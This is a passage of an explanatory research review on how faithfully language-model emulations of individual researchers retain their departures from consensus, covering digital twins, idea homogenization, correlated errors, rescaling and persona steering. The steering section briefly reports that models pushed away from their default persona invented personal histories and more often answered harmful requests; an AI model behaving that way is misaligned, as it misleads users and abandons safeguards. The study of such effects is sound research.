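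More information about the person improved the predictions only slightly. With GPT-4.1, the squared correlation between predicted and real deviations was 0.10% when the prompt contained nothing about the person, 2.19% with basic demographic facts, and 4.44% with the full record of the person's earlier answers. Other models, including the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 2.19% and 3.44%, so using a newer model did not help. The relevance of the information seems to have mattered more than its quantity, since the twins did much better on policy questions than on others.

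The records contained more information than the model extracted from them. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, reached 9.00% with the same records. However, it had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting, and no such answers would exist for a problem that researchers haven't considered yet.

These results allow a rough estimate of retention (w). On average, w is the correlation between the real and emulated deviations multiplied by the ratio of the emulated spread to the real one. In the data from Peng and colleagues' studies, the correlation was about 0.24 after removing the twins' own average answer to each question. On a typical question the twins' answers were 63% as spread out as people's, which gives a w of 0.15. If people's answers were as noisy as in the repeated survey, correcting for that noise raises w to about 0.25.

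Suppose the field would recommend spending 80% of the checking budget on behavioural tests, and R would recommend 10%. If R's emulation kept a quarter of her deviation from the field (w = 0.25), it would recommend 62.5%. But w could easily average 0.25 and still be nearly 0 on the questions furthest from anything she had written.

### More variety, less of the person

Fine-tuning made the twins' answers almost as varied as those of humans. Ahn and colleagues compared the twins based on GPT-4.1 with a version given extra training on the participants' earlier answers. This training widened the spread of answers on a typical question from 63% of the human level to 93%.

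The fine-tuned twins had also become worse at imitating specific individuals. The person-by-item signal they recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variance in deviations. In a second dataset, where the fine-tuning was lighter and the model smaller, it fell from 5.67 to 0.52 points. The fine-tuned twins were no better at predicting the average answers either. In the first dataset, the correlation between their averages and the human ones fell from 0.77 to 0.59.

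Emulations can preserve the variety of views in a group while getting each person's view wrong. Suppose R would recommend 10% for behavioural tests and her conventional colleague would recommend 80%, but their emulations recommend the reverse. This may do little harm if the laboratory wants a range of views, but it is badly misleading if the laboratory wants to know what R thinks because she has been right before.

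A third comparison tested how well fine-tuning carries over to new studies. A model fine-tuned on 170 social science studies reached a squared correlation of 7.57% with people's deviations in those studies, but only 0.73% in 40 studies it hadn't trained on. GPT-4o-mini, without fine-tuning, reached 1.77% in the same 40. With an alternative training method, the squared correlation fell less, from 3.65% to 1.83%, but the result on the new studies was barely better than GPT-4o-mini's. Testing such a model only on the studies it was trained on would overstate how well it predicts individuals in new ones.

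Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found much the same with a different set of language models. Their data overlap with Ahn and colleagues' but include a separate survey from the pandemic. On individual questions, the correlations between people's answers and their twins' answers were mostly below 0.30 in the first survey. When Zhang and Ma adjusted the twins' answers to match the human distribution, the correlations fell in every condition. Giving the twins only the information most relevant to a personality trait worked nearly as well as giving them everything.

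They also looked for, and consistently found, the pattern that reversion should produce, in which twins guess too high for people who answer low and too low for people who answer high. Noise would produce some of this pattern even with an ideal predictor, because people's most extreme answers are partly accidental. But the pattern was weakest when the twins had the fullest or most relevant information about the person, as one would expect if missing information causes part of the reversion.

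### Beliefs under challenge

Contrarians constantly have to defend their answers, which survey questions seldom require. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past, ten of them real historical figures. For each character, the researchers collected statements that the character would probably have accepted but that are false by today's standards. One for Darwin was that light waves travel through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

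Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 300 questions and answers for each character, written in that character's voice by another language model. When asked for its name, birthplace and occupation, the model stayed in character 98.4% of the time. But when they had it state one of the character's beliefs and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," it stood by the belief in only 14.2% of cases.

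The fine-tuned model reasoned from the belief 34.5% of the time when asked questions whose answers depended on it but didn't restate it. An emulated researcher has to do something close to this on a new problem.

A more thorough method trained the model on a description of the character's worldview and on self-descriptions in the character's voice. It raised the rate of defending beliefs to 62.3% and the rate of reasoning from them to 70.1%. So a model can keep defending a character's beliefs after someone mentions the experts. A smaller model, Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters, reached only 41.6% and 53.8% with the same method.

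This is probably the nearest thing to a test on dissenting beliefs, but it differs from emulating a contrarian in important ways. Most educated people of Darwin's time accepted the aether, so he wasn't dissenting from anyone he knew. The model also had overwhelming evidence that the statements were false. On an open research question, the pull towards the usual answer should be weaker because the training data contain no settled answer. A good emulation also shouldn't defend every belief no matter what. R would ignore a bare appeal to the experts, but she might well change her mind if one of them had a good argument. Sturgeon and colleagues' challenge didn't include one.

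### The missing test on contrarians

No published study seems to have selected heterodox researchers, given their emulations new problems and scored only the deviations from consensus. The evidence closest to research comes from studies of prominent AI researchers and randomly chosen scientists, while the evidence on deviations comes from studies of the public.

Retention for survey respondents may overestimate or underestimate retention for researchers. Someone's taste in news stories or luxury goods can be nearly arbitrary and unconnected to their other answers. A researcher's positions are more connected because they follow partly from stated reasons. If R has explained why a capable system would recognise a test, a good reasoner could apply that explanation to a group of agents without having seen her discuss one. Retention could therefore be higher for researchers. But a research answer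 has many more parts than a rating, and an emulation can get the first step right and depart from R's reasoning at the second.

Gu and colleagues also gave their models little text from each researcher. The extracted passages came to about 460 tokens per paper, or perhaps 6,500 words in all for a typical researcher, including the papers on the held-out topic. Some of the people alignment researchers would most like to emulate have published a hundred times as much, often in informal arguments that show their reasoning better than a paper's introduction does. Emulations built from that much material could do better, but no one has tested them in the same way.

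The averages would not show whether contrarians differed from everyone else. Suppose ten of the 100 researchers were heterodox. If giving GPT-5.1 each researcher's earlier papers raised its similarity score by 0.3 for those ten and lowered it by about 0.06 for the other 90, the overall change would be −0.02, which is what Gu and colleagues found. Their result is equally compatible with the contrarians doing worst of all.

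Existing data could narrow this down. Someone could take the researchers whose real approach was furthest from what the model proposed without reading anyone's papers, and check whether their own earlier papers moved the model towards that approach. Because these cases would be selected for the generic answer's low scores, almost any change to the prompt might look like an improvement. A fair test would therefore compare the results with those from giving the model another researcher's papers on the same problems, and with fresh runs of the generic model that weren't used to select the cases. To measure deviation from the field as well as from the model's default answers, someone would also have to ask other researchers how they would approach those problems.

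## Whether emulations of different researchers stay different

A laboratory that emulates ten researchers presumably wants ten different opinions. Knowing how much of each person an emulation retains isn't enough to tell whether the laboratory gets them, because unfaithful emulations might each make different errors or all make the same ones.

Suppose the laboratory plants flaws in a large group of cooperating agents and asks what share of them behavioural tests will catch. The field predicts 80%. R, who distrusts such tests, predicts 10%, and a second contrarian, who thinks the field underrates them, predicts 95%. The tests catch 40%. R was 30 points too low and the other contrarian was 55 too high, so their average of 52.5% is off by only 12.5 points. Emulations that keep a fifth of each researcher's deviation from the field predict 66% and 83%. These predictions are 17 points apart, compared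 with 85 for the researchers, so the laboratory gets something close to one opinion. Each emulation is closer to the truth than the person it imitates, but both are too high, so their errors no longer offset each other and their average is off by 34.5 points.

### What a model proposes when it imitates nobody

An emulation that reverts to the model's habits will propose what the model usually proposes, so the variety of those proposals matters. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared ideas from nine language models with those in 11,683 published papers, about half from machine learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model identified the earlier studies that had most directly led to it, usually about six. Each of the nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those studies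 and proposed one new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the ideas, including its own, into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method.

Connecting separate lines of work was the motivation for 12.1% of the human ideas and for between 47.1% and 64.2% of the ideas from each of the nine models. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas.

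Chen and colleagues summarised the variety of each set with its normalised entropy. If p is the share of ideas in a category, then:

**normalised entropy = −(sum of p × log p over the seven categories) / log 7**

The score is 0 if every idea falls into one category and 1 if the ideas are spread evenly over all seven. For motivations, the human ideas scored 0.926 and the models' ideas scored between 0.550 and 0.758. For methods, the human ideas scored 0.920 and the models' ideas scored between 0.723 and 0.879. The human motivations were about as varied as an even split among six categories, compared with three or four for the models' motivations.

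Models from different developers also proposed similar ideas. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, the ideas that Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed for the same paper averaged 0.83. Qwen's similarity to the human idea was 0.72, and DeepSeek's was 0.78. Letting the two models reason at length before answering increased the share of connecting ideas from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek.

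The task may favour connections, since the obvious way to get one idea out of six papers is to combine them. The original prompt also described the model as skilled at "synthesizing" ideas, but when Chen and colleagues removed that wording, the number of connecting ideas fell only from 5,807 to 5,247 for Qwen, and for DeepSeek it rose. A bigger difference is that the human authors started from years of experience and failed attempts rather than six abstracts, and peer reviewers had already rejected many competing papers.

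These models were not imitating anyone, so the figures describe what an emulation would fall back on if it reverted. They don't show how often emulations revert. The models' habit of connecting things would be particularly damaging to contrarians. When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to a single main action, "replace" accounted for 9.1% of the human ideas and 0.9% of those from the two models. R wants to replace behavioural tests with evidence from a system's internals, but a model with this habit would be more likely to suggest combining the two.

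Ideas can be less varied without being worse. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas from MBA students with 200 from GPT-4, a 2023 language model. The products were meant for college students and had to sell for $50 or less. College-age Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each one. The average was 40.4% for the students' ideas and 46.4% for GPT-4's, or 49.3% when the prompt included examples of earlier successes. GPT-4 also produced 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas. But its ideas were much more alike, with an average similarity of 0.41 to 0.43, compared with 0.22 for the students' ideas.

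GPT-4's ideas were more alike in content than the students' ideas, but their quality varied about as much. This complicates the claim that reversion ruins a search for the best idea, because such a search depends on the spread of quality. People were also less willing to buy a student's idea the further it was from anything GPT-4 had proposed. Perhaps most outlying ideas are bad. Shoppers, like other judges, may also have trouble recognising a good idea when it is unfamiliar.

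### Profiles and starting points

Unlike these models, an emulation has information about a particular person. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, examined how far such information keeps a model's suggestions distinct. In a pilot, they gave Claude Haiku, a small language model, the biographies and publication titles of 24 researchers in three areas of AI, and asked it for one future research direction for each. After they merged near-duplicates, 22 directions remained. The repeats were two pairs, both about measuring uncertainty in clinical image analysis.

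So the model did not give everyone the same answer. But the test was easy to pass, because a proposal about medical scans is unlikely to duplicate one about video. Emulations of ten alignment researchers answering the same question would not have this difference in subject to keep them apart. Xu and colleagues also counted two directions as duplicates only if their similarity was at least 0.8. And the model was suggesting what the researchers could usefully do next, not predicting what they would choose.

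The main study covered 95 AI researchers in five subfields and measured how similar each suggested direction was to its nearest neighbour in the set. When the model had only biographies and titles, the average similarity was 0.704. It then received a much fuller profile of each person, drawn partly from abstracts, which described how their work had developed, what they had built and which open problems they had identified. The new directions suited the researchers slightly better, according to the model that scored them, but were no more different from one another, with an average similarity of 0.706.

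Xu and colleagues therefore built a system, DivAlign, that chooses the directions as a set. The model writes five candidates for each researcher and scores each candidate's fit from 0 to 1, according to whether the researcher could carry it out, could engage critically with the relevant literature, and would learn something. The program then repeatedly picks, from all the researchers who still have no direction, the candidate with the highest value of:

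**fit − λ × redundancy**

Redundancy is the candidate's similarity to the closest direction already chosen, and λ is the weight given to it. Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.2. A candidate with a fit of 0.80 and a redundancy of 0.70 therefore scores 0.66, lower than the 0.68 for a candidate with a fit of 0.76 and a redundancy of 0.40.

DivAlign reduced nearest-neighbour similarity to 0.608, from 0.663 when every researcher received their best-fitting candidate. Average similarity across all pairs fell from 0.331 with the basic profiles to 0.294. Sixteen AI researchers compared sets of five directions without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred DivAlign's sets more often than those from the basic profiles for breadth, distinctness and quality.

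The system also kept 99.9% of the fit score, but this means little because the score barely distinguished one candidate from another. The best-fitting candidates averaged 0.774, while directions the model wrote singly, with no selection, averaged 0.772. When a second model rescored the candidates, the same candidate came out on top for 30.5% of the researchers, compared with 20% expected by chance. Language models did all of this scoring, and none of the 95 researchers judged whether the directions suited them.

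A rule like this could also make a set of emulations more varied than the people they emulate. If R and an ally would both propose studying the agents' internals, the rule would tend to give one emulation a different proposal because the other had already made that one.

Copies of one model can diverge usefully even when their prompts contain nothing about a person. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem, a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people may one day have to teach systems more capable than themselves, and the aim is for the student to learn more than the teacher knows. The score, called the performance gap recovered, is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it performs as well as it possibly could. Two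 human researchers spent seven days refining earlier methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies, which shared their findings and code, reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work.

Anthropic had given each copy a deliberately vague suggestion about where to begin. One suggestion was to use interpretability tools, and another was to reweight the training data. Without these suggestions, the copies all quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. They still scored almost three times as high as the humans, which would put their score a little under 0.7.

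This is good evidence that identical copies converge and that convergence hurts their results, even on a problem where every idea gets an objective score. It also weakens the case for using emulations mainly for variety, since giving each copy of a generic AI researcher one vague line was enough to get much of the benefit. The line might help less on a question with no score, where the copies would have no way to see that an unusual idea had worked. The methods also did not always transfer. The best one reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

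Giving a model a persona is closer to emulating a researcher than giving it a vague starting point is, but personas have had mixed effects on the variety of ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues measured variety as 1 minus the average similarity between ideas, and students' product ideas scored 0.773. GPT-4o scored 0.679 by default and 0.757 when the prompts included randomly generated personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. Pooling ideas from four developers' models gave 0.763. More eccentric personas produced ideas that were less like the students' but still similar to one another. When Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed another team's data on business ideas, they found that random personas had made the ideas more alike in all four comparisons.

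They found that the variety of GPT-4o's ideas fell to 0.452 when it produced each one in a new session, presumably because it could no longer see its earlier ideas and avoid repeating them. Running emulations separately could have the same effect.

### How many opinions ten emulations are worth

In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a program correctly identified which of 43 personas had written a given post or comment in 32.6% of cases, compared with 2.3% for guessing. The personas clearly remained distinguishable, but this doesn't show that their judgements were independent, because answers can differ in voice and subject and still contain the same mistake.

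Independence depends on the correlation between errors, written ρ. Suppose n answers have errors of the same variance, s², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance s² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. An average of m independent answers would have an error variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent answers that the n correlated ones are worth:

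**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

Ten emulations count as ten independent ones if the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, but as only 10/9.1, or about 1.1, if ρ is 0.9. Adding more hardly helps at that correlation, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. A thousand emulations would still count as about 1.1.

There seem to be no measurements of ρ for emulated researchers, but there are some for other uses of language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models with figures for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough estimates of quantities. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026) is the closest to emulation, since it had copies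 of one model make medical diagnoses under the same persona or different ones.

| Who answered | Task | Correlation of errors | Ten would count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | Forecasting | 0.1 to 0.3 | 5.3 to 2.7 |
| Models from three companies | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Models from seven families | Judging sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Different small models | Estimating quantities | 0.59 | 1.6 |
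| One small model, run twice | Estimating quantities | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| One model, different personas | Medical diagnosis | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| One model, same persona | Medical diagnosis | 0.69 | 1.4 |

Correlations depend on the questions, so only rows with the same task are comparable. In the diagnosis experiment, giving ten copies different personas added only about a tenth of an independent opinion. With a second model, the correlation fell from 0.667 to 0.644, which could be chance. A persona whose role is to doubt may lower the correlation more. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a sceptic and an advocate checked claims against evidence, and the correlation between their errors ranged from 0.29 on one dataset to 0.98 on another. But a persona that doubts in general would not necessarily doubt what R doubts.

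Shared errors also make agreement less informative than it looks. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and answered about 91% of those correctly. Independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. A laboratory would therefore have much less reason to trust a safety plan approved by ten emulated researchers than one approved separately by ten real researchers.

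Reversion would increase ρ even if the emulations added no mistakes of their own. Suppose each researcher's error is the field's error plus that person's deviation, and the deviations are unrelated to one another and to the field's error. Let B be the variance of the field's error and D the variance of the deviations. Emulations with retention w then have:

**ρ = B / (B + w²D)**

If D is four times B, the researchers' own errors correlate at 0.2, and ten researchers count as 3.6 independent ones. At w = 0.5, the emulations' errors correlate at 0.5, and ten emulations count as 1.8. At w = 0.25, which is roughly what the survey twins retained after correcting for noise, the correlation is 0.8 and ten count as 1.2.

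A panel with a low effective number can still have an accurate average, because the number compares the panel only with one of its own members. In this example, ten emulations with w = 0.25 have a more accurate average than the ten researchers, because the deviations are all mistakes. But the laboratory gains very little by consulting ten emulations instead of one. If contrarians' deviations tend to correct the field's errors, as R's did with the planted flaws, reversion can also make the average less accurate.

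### Estimating the correlation for emulated researchers

Estimating ρ would require questions whose answers become known later, such as the results of unpublished alignment experiments. Several researchers who are known to disagree would predict the results, and so would their emulations. With 100 questions and a measured correlation of 0.65 between two emulations, the true value could plausibly be between 0.52 and 0.75. Ten emulations would count as between 1.3 and 1.8 independent ones, which is precise enough to be useful.

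The emulations' errors should be measured from the true answers, not from the researchers' own predictions. In the example of the planted flaws, R's emulation predicted 56 points higher than R, while the other contrarian's emulation predicted 12 points lower than that person. Both emulations had moved towards the field's answer and ended up wrong on the same side of the true answer. Measured from the researchers' predictions, their errors go in opposite directions and so look independent.

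The experimenter would also need to find out where the correlation comes from. They could run the same emulation twice, emulate different researchers on one model, and emulate the same researcher on different models. If changing the researcher reduces the correlation less than changing the model does, the answers depend more on the model than on the researcher. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked product data. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so changing the prompt reduced the correlation less than changing the family did.

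Some of the correlation would be legitimate. Researchers who have all read the same misleading paper may make the same mistake, and faithful emulations of them should make it too. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) distinguishes this shared evidence from errors that agents share because they run on the same model, and shows that adding agents or varying their prompts cannot remove errors common to all of them. The researchers' own predictions would indicate roughly how much correlation to expect from shared evidence. They would also show whether some people's errors are much larger than others', as a contrarian's might be. If so, the formula would need adjusting, because it gives the exact variance of the average only when everyone's errors have the same variance (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026).

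None of this works for conceptual questions that may never have an agreed answer. The best substitute is probably to ask the researchers and their emulations the same questions and compare how much each group's answers vary. If the researchers' estimates ranged from 10% to 95% and the emulations' from 66% to 83%, the emulations would have lost most of the disagreement, although nobody could tell whether they had converged on a wrong answer.

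## Ways to recover lost deviations, and their limits

In the example of the planted flaws, the field predicted 80%, and the emulations of R and the other contrarian predicted 66% and 83%, because each kept only a fifth of the researcher's deviation from the field. Rescaling, which here means multiplying each emulation's deviation by five, recovers the researchers' own predictions of 10% and 95%. It seldom works so well in practice.

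### Rescaling

In the retention formula, multiplying the emulation's departure from the consensus by 1/w gives:

**rescaled answer = consensus + the person's deviation + error / w**

Rescaling recovers the whole deviation but multiplies any error in the emulation by the same factor. If the emulation of R is 3 points too high, at 69%, rescaling turns its departure of −11 points from the consensus into −55 and gives a prediction of 25%. If the emulation is 3 points too low, the rescaled prediction is −5%, which is impossible.

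Rescaling also leaves the correlation r between the emulated and real deviations exactly as it was, so it adds no information about the person. If the two sets of deviations follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, the emulation departs from the consensus in the right direction with probability:

**1/2 + arcsin(r) / π**

An emulation that explains a tenth of the variance in people's deviations (r of about 0.32) departs in the right direction about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the four survey datasets that Ahn and colleagues analysed, only a political survey reached a tenth, at 10.8%. The lowest, at 1.8%, corresponds to the right direction about 54% of the time.

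With the same r, an emulation would get the direction right more often for people far from the consensus, about 75% of the time for someone two standard deviations away. But r may be lower for such people. When Di Cursi and colleagues had models imitate social-media users, the imitations were less convincing for people with unusually high or low personality traits, and often drifted back towards average answers.

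The multiplication also requires knowing w and what the emulation has fallen back on. Suppose both emulations have lost everything about their researchers and give the model's habitual answer, which happens to be 66%. Rescaling turns both answers into 10%. This appears to recover R perfectly, but it also assigns 10% to the contrarian who would have said 95%.

### Restoring the spread

Statisticians have a more cautious way of stretching estimates. Jaffe, Ignatiadis and Sen (2025), in *Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes, and Optimal Transport*, trace the problem it addresses to astronomy. Arthur Eddington had devised a formula for correcting noisy measurements of stars, and in 1940 he complained that astronomers were misusing it by treating the distribution of the corrected values as the distribution of the true ones. The corrected values vary less than the true ones. If the true values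 and the noise each have a variance of 1, the raw measurements have a variance of 2. The best estimate halves each measurement's distance from the average, so the estimates have a variance of only 0.5.

Constrained Bayes estimation, which Thomas Louis introduced in 1984 and Malay Ghosh generalised in 1992, looks for the most accurate estimates that also have the right average and the right variance. The solution moves every estimate away from the average by the same factor. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) gives it as:

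**stretch = √(1 + average remaining uncertainty / variance of the estimates)**

The remaining uncertainty is the variance of the true value around its estimate. In the astronomy example, this and the variance of the estimates are both 0.5, so the stretch is about 1.41, and the mean squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.59. Jaffe and colleagues show that restoring the variance at most doubles the error of the best estimates.

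The comparison of options below assumes that the emulation explains a tenth of the variance in deviations and that the real deviations have a standard deviation of 1.

| Answer given | Share of the deviation kept, on average | Standard deviation of the emulated deviations | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The consensus every time | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The best guess | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| The best guess with its spread restored | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.37 |
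| The best guess multiplied by 1/w | 1.00 | 3.16 | 9.00 |

Full rescaling is nine times worse than giving the field's answer. It would beat the field's answer only if the emulation explained more than half of the variance in deviations. Restoring the spread does less damage, but it would beat the field's answer only if the emulation explained more than a quarter of that variance.

Constrained Bayes is useful for looking at a whole set of answers. Jaffe and colleagues analysed a marketing experiment in which the best estimates suggested that promotional emails had increased visits to a website in almost every group of customers. After constrained Bayes restored the right variance, some groups showed a negative effect. A laboratory that polled its emulations could similarly get the false impression that no researcher would object to a plan. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, the survey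 twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, so a poll of emulations would probably need this correction.

However, stretching the differences between emulations would not identify who objects. If R trusts behavioural tests less than her conventional colleague does, but her emulation trusts them more than the colleague's does, stretching widens the gap in the wrong direction. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on the survey twins, making their answers more varied but less like those of the individuals they imitated.

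The method also matches only the average and the variance, and it works poorly when the true distribution is very lopsided, as in a field where nine researchers agree and one holds a very different view. Some versions match the whole distribution, but someone would first have to estimate how researchers' real opinions on the new problem are distributed.

### Steering a model away from its default persona

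A builder can intervene while the model is writing an answer instead of correcting it afterwards. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal difference between a model's usual persona, the helpful Assistant, and other characters it can play. They studied three open models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, none of which were frontier models.

Lu and colleagues began with 275 characters, including reviewers, pirates and ghosts. For each character, the model answered 240 questions under five prompts. They discarded the answers in which it had not played the part, then averaged its activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text) over the rest to get a vector for each character. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default Assistant minus the average for the other characters. To steer a model away from the Assistant, they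 shifted its activations along this axis as it wrote.

Their description of the Assistant helps explain why an emulation reverts to the model's habits. The generalist, the interpreter and the synthesizer were among the characters closest to the Assistant. The zealot was among the furthest away in two of the three models. The Assistant therefore seems likely to look for a compromise between R and the field, so moving an emulation away from it sounds promising.

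Lu and colleagues tested steering on 50 roles near the Assistant, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. Without steering, the models usually accepted the role but still identified themselves as AI. A moderate push away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt the role completely. Qwen's economist claimed to have been born in São Paulo, and its debugger gave its name as Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of experience. A stronger push produced mystical or theatrical prose, such as a debugger's prayer to the god of the code.

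Qwen invented Alex Carter because moving along the axis takes a model away from the Assistant but not toward any particular person. The end farthest from the Assistant is an average of hundreds of characters who have little in common except that they are unlike the Assistant. R and a colleague who trusts behavioural tests would probably be close together among these characters because both are careful technical researchers, even though they disagree about the question that matters. When an emulation of a real person includes invented experiences, they add to the error term.

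Technical work also tends to return models to the Assistant persona. In simulated conversations, requests for technical explanations, practical instructions and well-defined tasks kept the models near their default. In one case, Qwen was playing a dealer in illegal financial information. After several requests for explanations, it drifted back to the Assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. If emulated researchers behave similarly, R's emulation could sound less like her when designing an experiment than when discussing her life.

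A builder could try to construct a direction for R specifically, by comparing the model's activations on her writing with its activations on other researchers' writing about the same subjects. It is unknown whether this direction would capture her judgement or mainly her prose style. Lu and colleagues studied broad character types and left profiles of preferences and values to future research. Steering also carries a safety risk, since models further from the Assistant were more likely to answer harmful requests.

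### Deriving answers from the researcher's premises

A more direct approach is to write down why the researcher disagrees with the field. The builder, ideally with the researcher's help, lists the researcher's premises, the methods they reject and why. The model then has to derive its answer from the list and cite the premise behind each step, so a reader can check the argument.

R's list might contain three premises: a capable system can recognise a test, a system that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, and evidence about a system's internals is harder to fake than its behaviour. When someone asks about a large group of cooperating agents, the model can reason that one agent that recognises a test could warn the others. It can then conclude that tests are even weaker evidence about the group than about one system, and that the laboratory should examine the messages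 between agents. R never wrote this, but she would probably accept it.

R would spend 10% of the budget on behavioural tests, but someone could accept all three premises and choose 5% or 30%. The number depends on what else the money could buy and how much R trusts current tools for studying internals. If the list doesn't cover these factors, the model has to choose a number itself, and will probably give its usual answer.

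The limited evidence suggests that models use explicit premises better than they extract them from papers. When Gu and colleagues gave models a researcher's earlier papers, scores for preserving that person's usual premises rose by 0.10 on a five-point scale for GPT-5.1 and did not rise for the other three models in their main comparison. By contrast, using a description of a historical character's worldview in training roughly doubled how often a model reasoned from that character's beliefs. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave models a person's actual personality scores instead of the person's posts, only GPT-4 used the scores convincingly, although answering a personality questionnaire from such scores is much more direct than developing a research plan from premises.

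This approach should work best for researchers who reach unusual conclusions by explicit argument from a few assumptions. Some of MIRI's researchers may qualify, since they have published long arguments about why they expect AI systems to become dangerous. The approach would do little for someone like Robin Warren, whose contribution began with noticing bacteria that other pathologists ignored. It also wouldn't work for a researcher who gives tidy reasons in print but chooses projects by a sense of what looks promising.

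### Caricature

A short list of premises can also turn a person into a caricature. *CoMPosT* (2023), a framework for detecting caricature in language-model simulations, defines a caricature as a simulation that captures something that really distinguishes the subject and exaggerates it in a way that makes the subject easier to identify. Capturing a difference is not enough to make a simulation a caricature, because people's opinions do differ.

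R distrusts behavioural tests only for systems that might hide something. If a hospital wanted to know whether a program misreads handwritten prescriptions, she would happily run it on a thousand of them and count the mistakes. An emulation built from the sentence "R rejects behavioural testing" might object to that too. For the group of agents, it might recommend spending nothing on tests instead of her 10%.

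The best-known examples of exaggeration come from politics. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), a study of caricatured personas in simulated social networks, describes earlier work in which synthetic answers resembled human ones on average but were more partisan within subgroups. That work concerned groups of ordinary people, but a famous contrarian may be especially easy to exaggerate because much of what others write about them concerns a few controversial opinions.

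The same emulation can show both caricature and reversion. It might exaggerate R's view whenever a question mentions behavioural tests and give the field's answer to everything else. Averaging over many questions could then give an acceptable value of w even if most of the answers were wrong.

Asking people whether an answer sounds like R is a poor way to detect exaggeration, because exaggeration makes her easier to recognise. A better test includes questions on which she agrees with the field for reasons she can explain. An emulation that rejects the prescription test has learned her slogan without her reason for it. The builder can then add the missing exception to the list, but compiling a long enough list would amount to asking R about everything.

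### The swap test

A laboratory can check for reversion without knowing what the researcher would have said. It asks the same model the same question three times, once with the researcher's name and writings, once with another researcher's, and once with neither. If the answers are indistinguishable, the emulation adds nothing specific to the researcher on that question.

Gu and colleagues used the same three conditions but compared each answer with the researcher's real work. Ahn and colleagues ran a related check on the survey twins after the fact. When they reassigned each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study, the squared correlation with people's real deviations fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036% across 10,000 reassignments. The twins' predictions therefore contained some information about particular people, though not much. Both checks needed the real person's answers,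 which a laboratory with a new problem doesn't have.

Suppose a laboratory runs each condition 20 times on three questions about its checking budget, using R's conventional colleague as the other researcher. These are invented average answers:

| Share of the budget for | Neither researcher | The colleague | R | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests of a single model | 62% | 65% | 22% | R's writings changed the answer |
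| Behavioural tests of a large group of agents | 62% | 64% | 60% | The emulation has nothing of R's to add |
| Outside auditors | 20% | 33% | 31% | Reading either researcher raises the figure |

If individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 2.5 points. R's material lowered the group of agents' answer by 2 points compared with no material, and the plausible range is from a 7-point decrease to a 3-point increase. R would have said 10%, so the emulation covered at most about 7 of the 52 points between the model's usual answer and hers. The laboratory doesn't know her answer, but it can see that her material made hardly any difference. It should take her name off the recommendation so that nobody mistakes it for her endorsement of behavioural tests.

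The third question shows why the test needs another researcher. The colleague's material changes the model's usual answer about auditors in the same way R's does, perhaps because both of them write about safety. Without that comparison, the laboratory could mistake the change for a view distinctive to R. It could also combine R's name with the colleague's papers. If the answer changes as much as it does with R's own papers, the model is relying on what it already associates with her name, which may be a caricature.

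Research plans in prose are harder to compare because R's vocabulary could identify her. One solution is to reduce each plan to a plain list of recommendations and ask someone who knows the field to sort the lists without seeing the names. With three equally common conditions, guessing would put a third of the lists in the right group. The sorter should also say whether the differences would change what the laboratory does, since a consistent preference for one statistical method over another might not.

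Indistinguishable answers show that R's material has added nothing to the answer, but they don't prove that the emulation is wrong. R may agree with the field on that question, or her ideas may be so influential that the model already uses them without her name.

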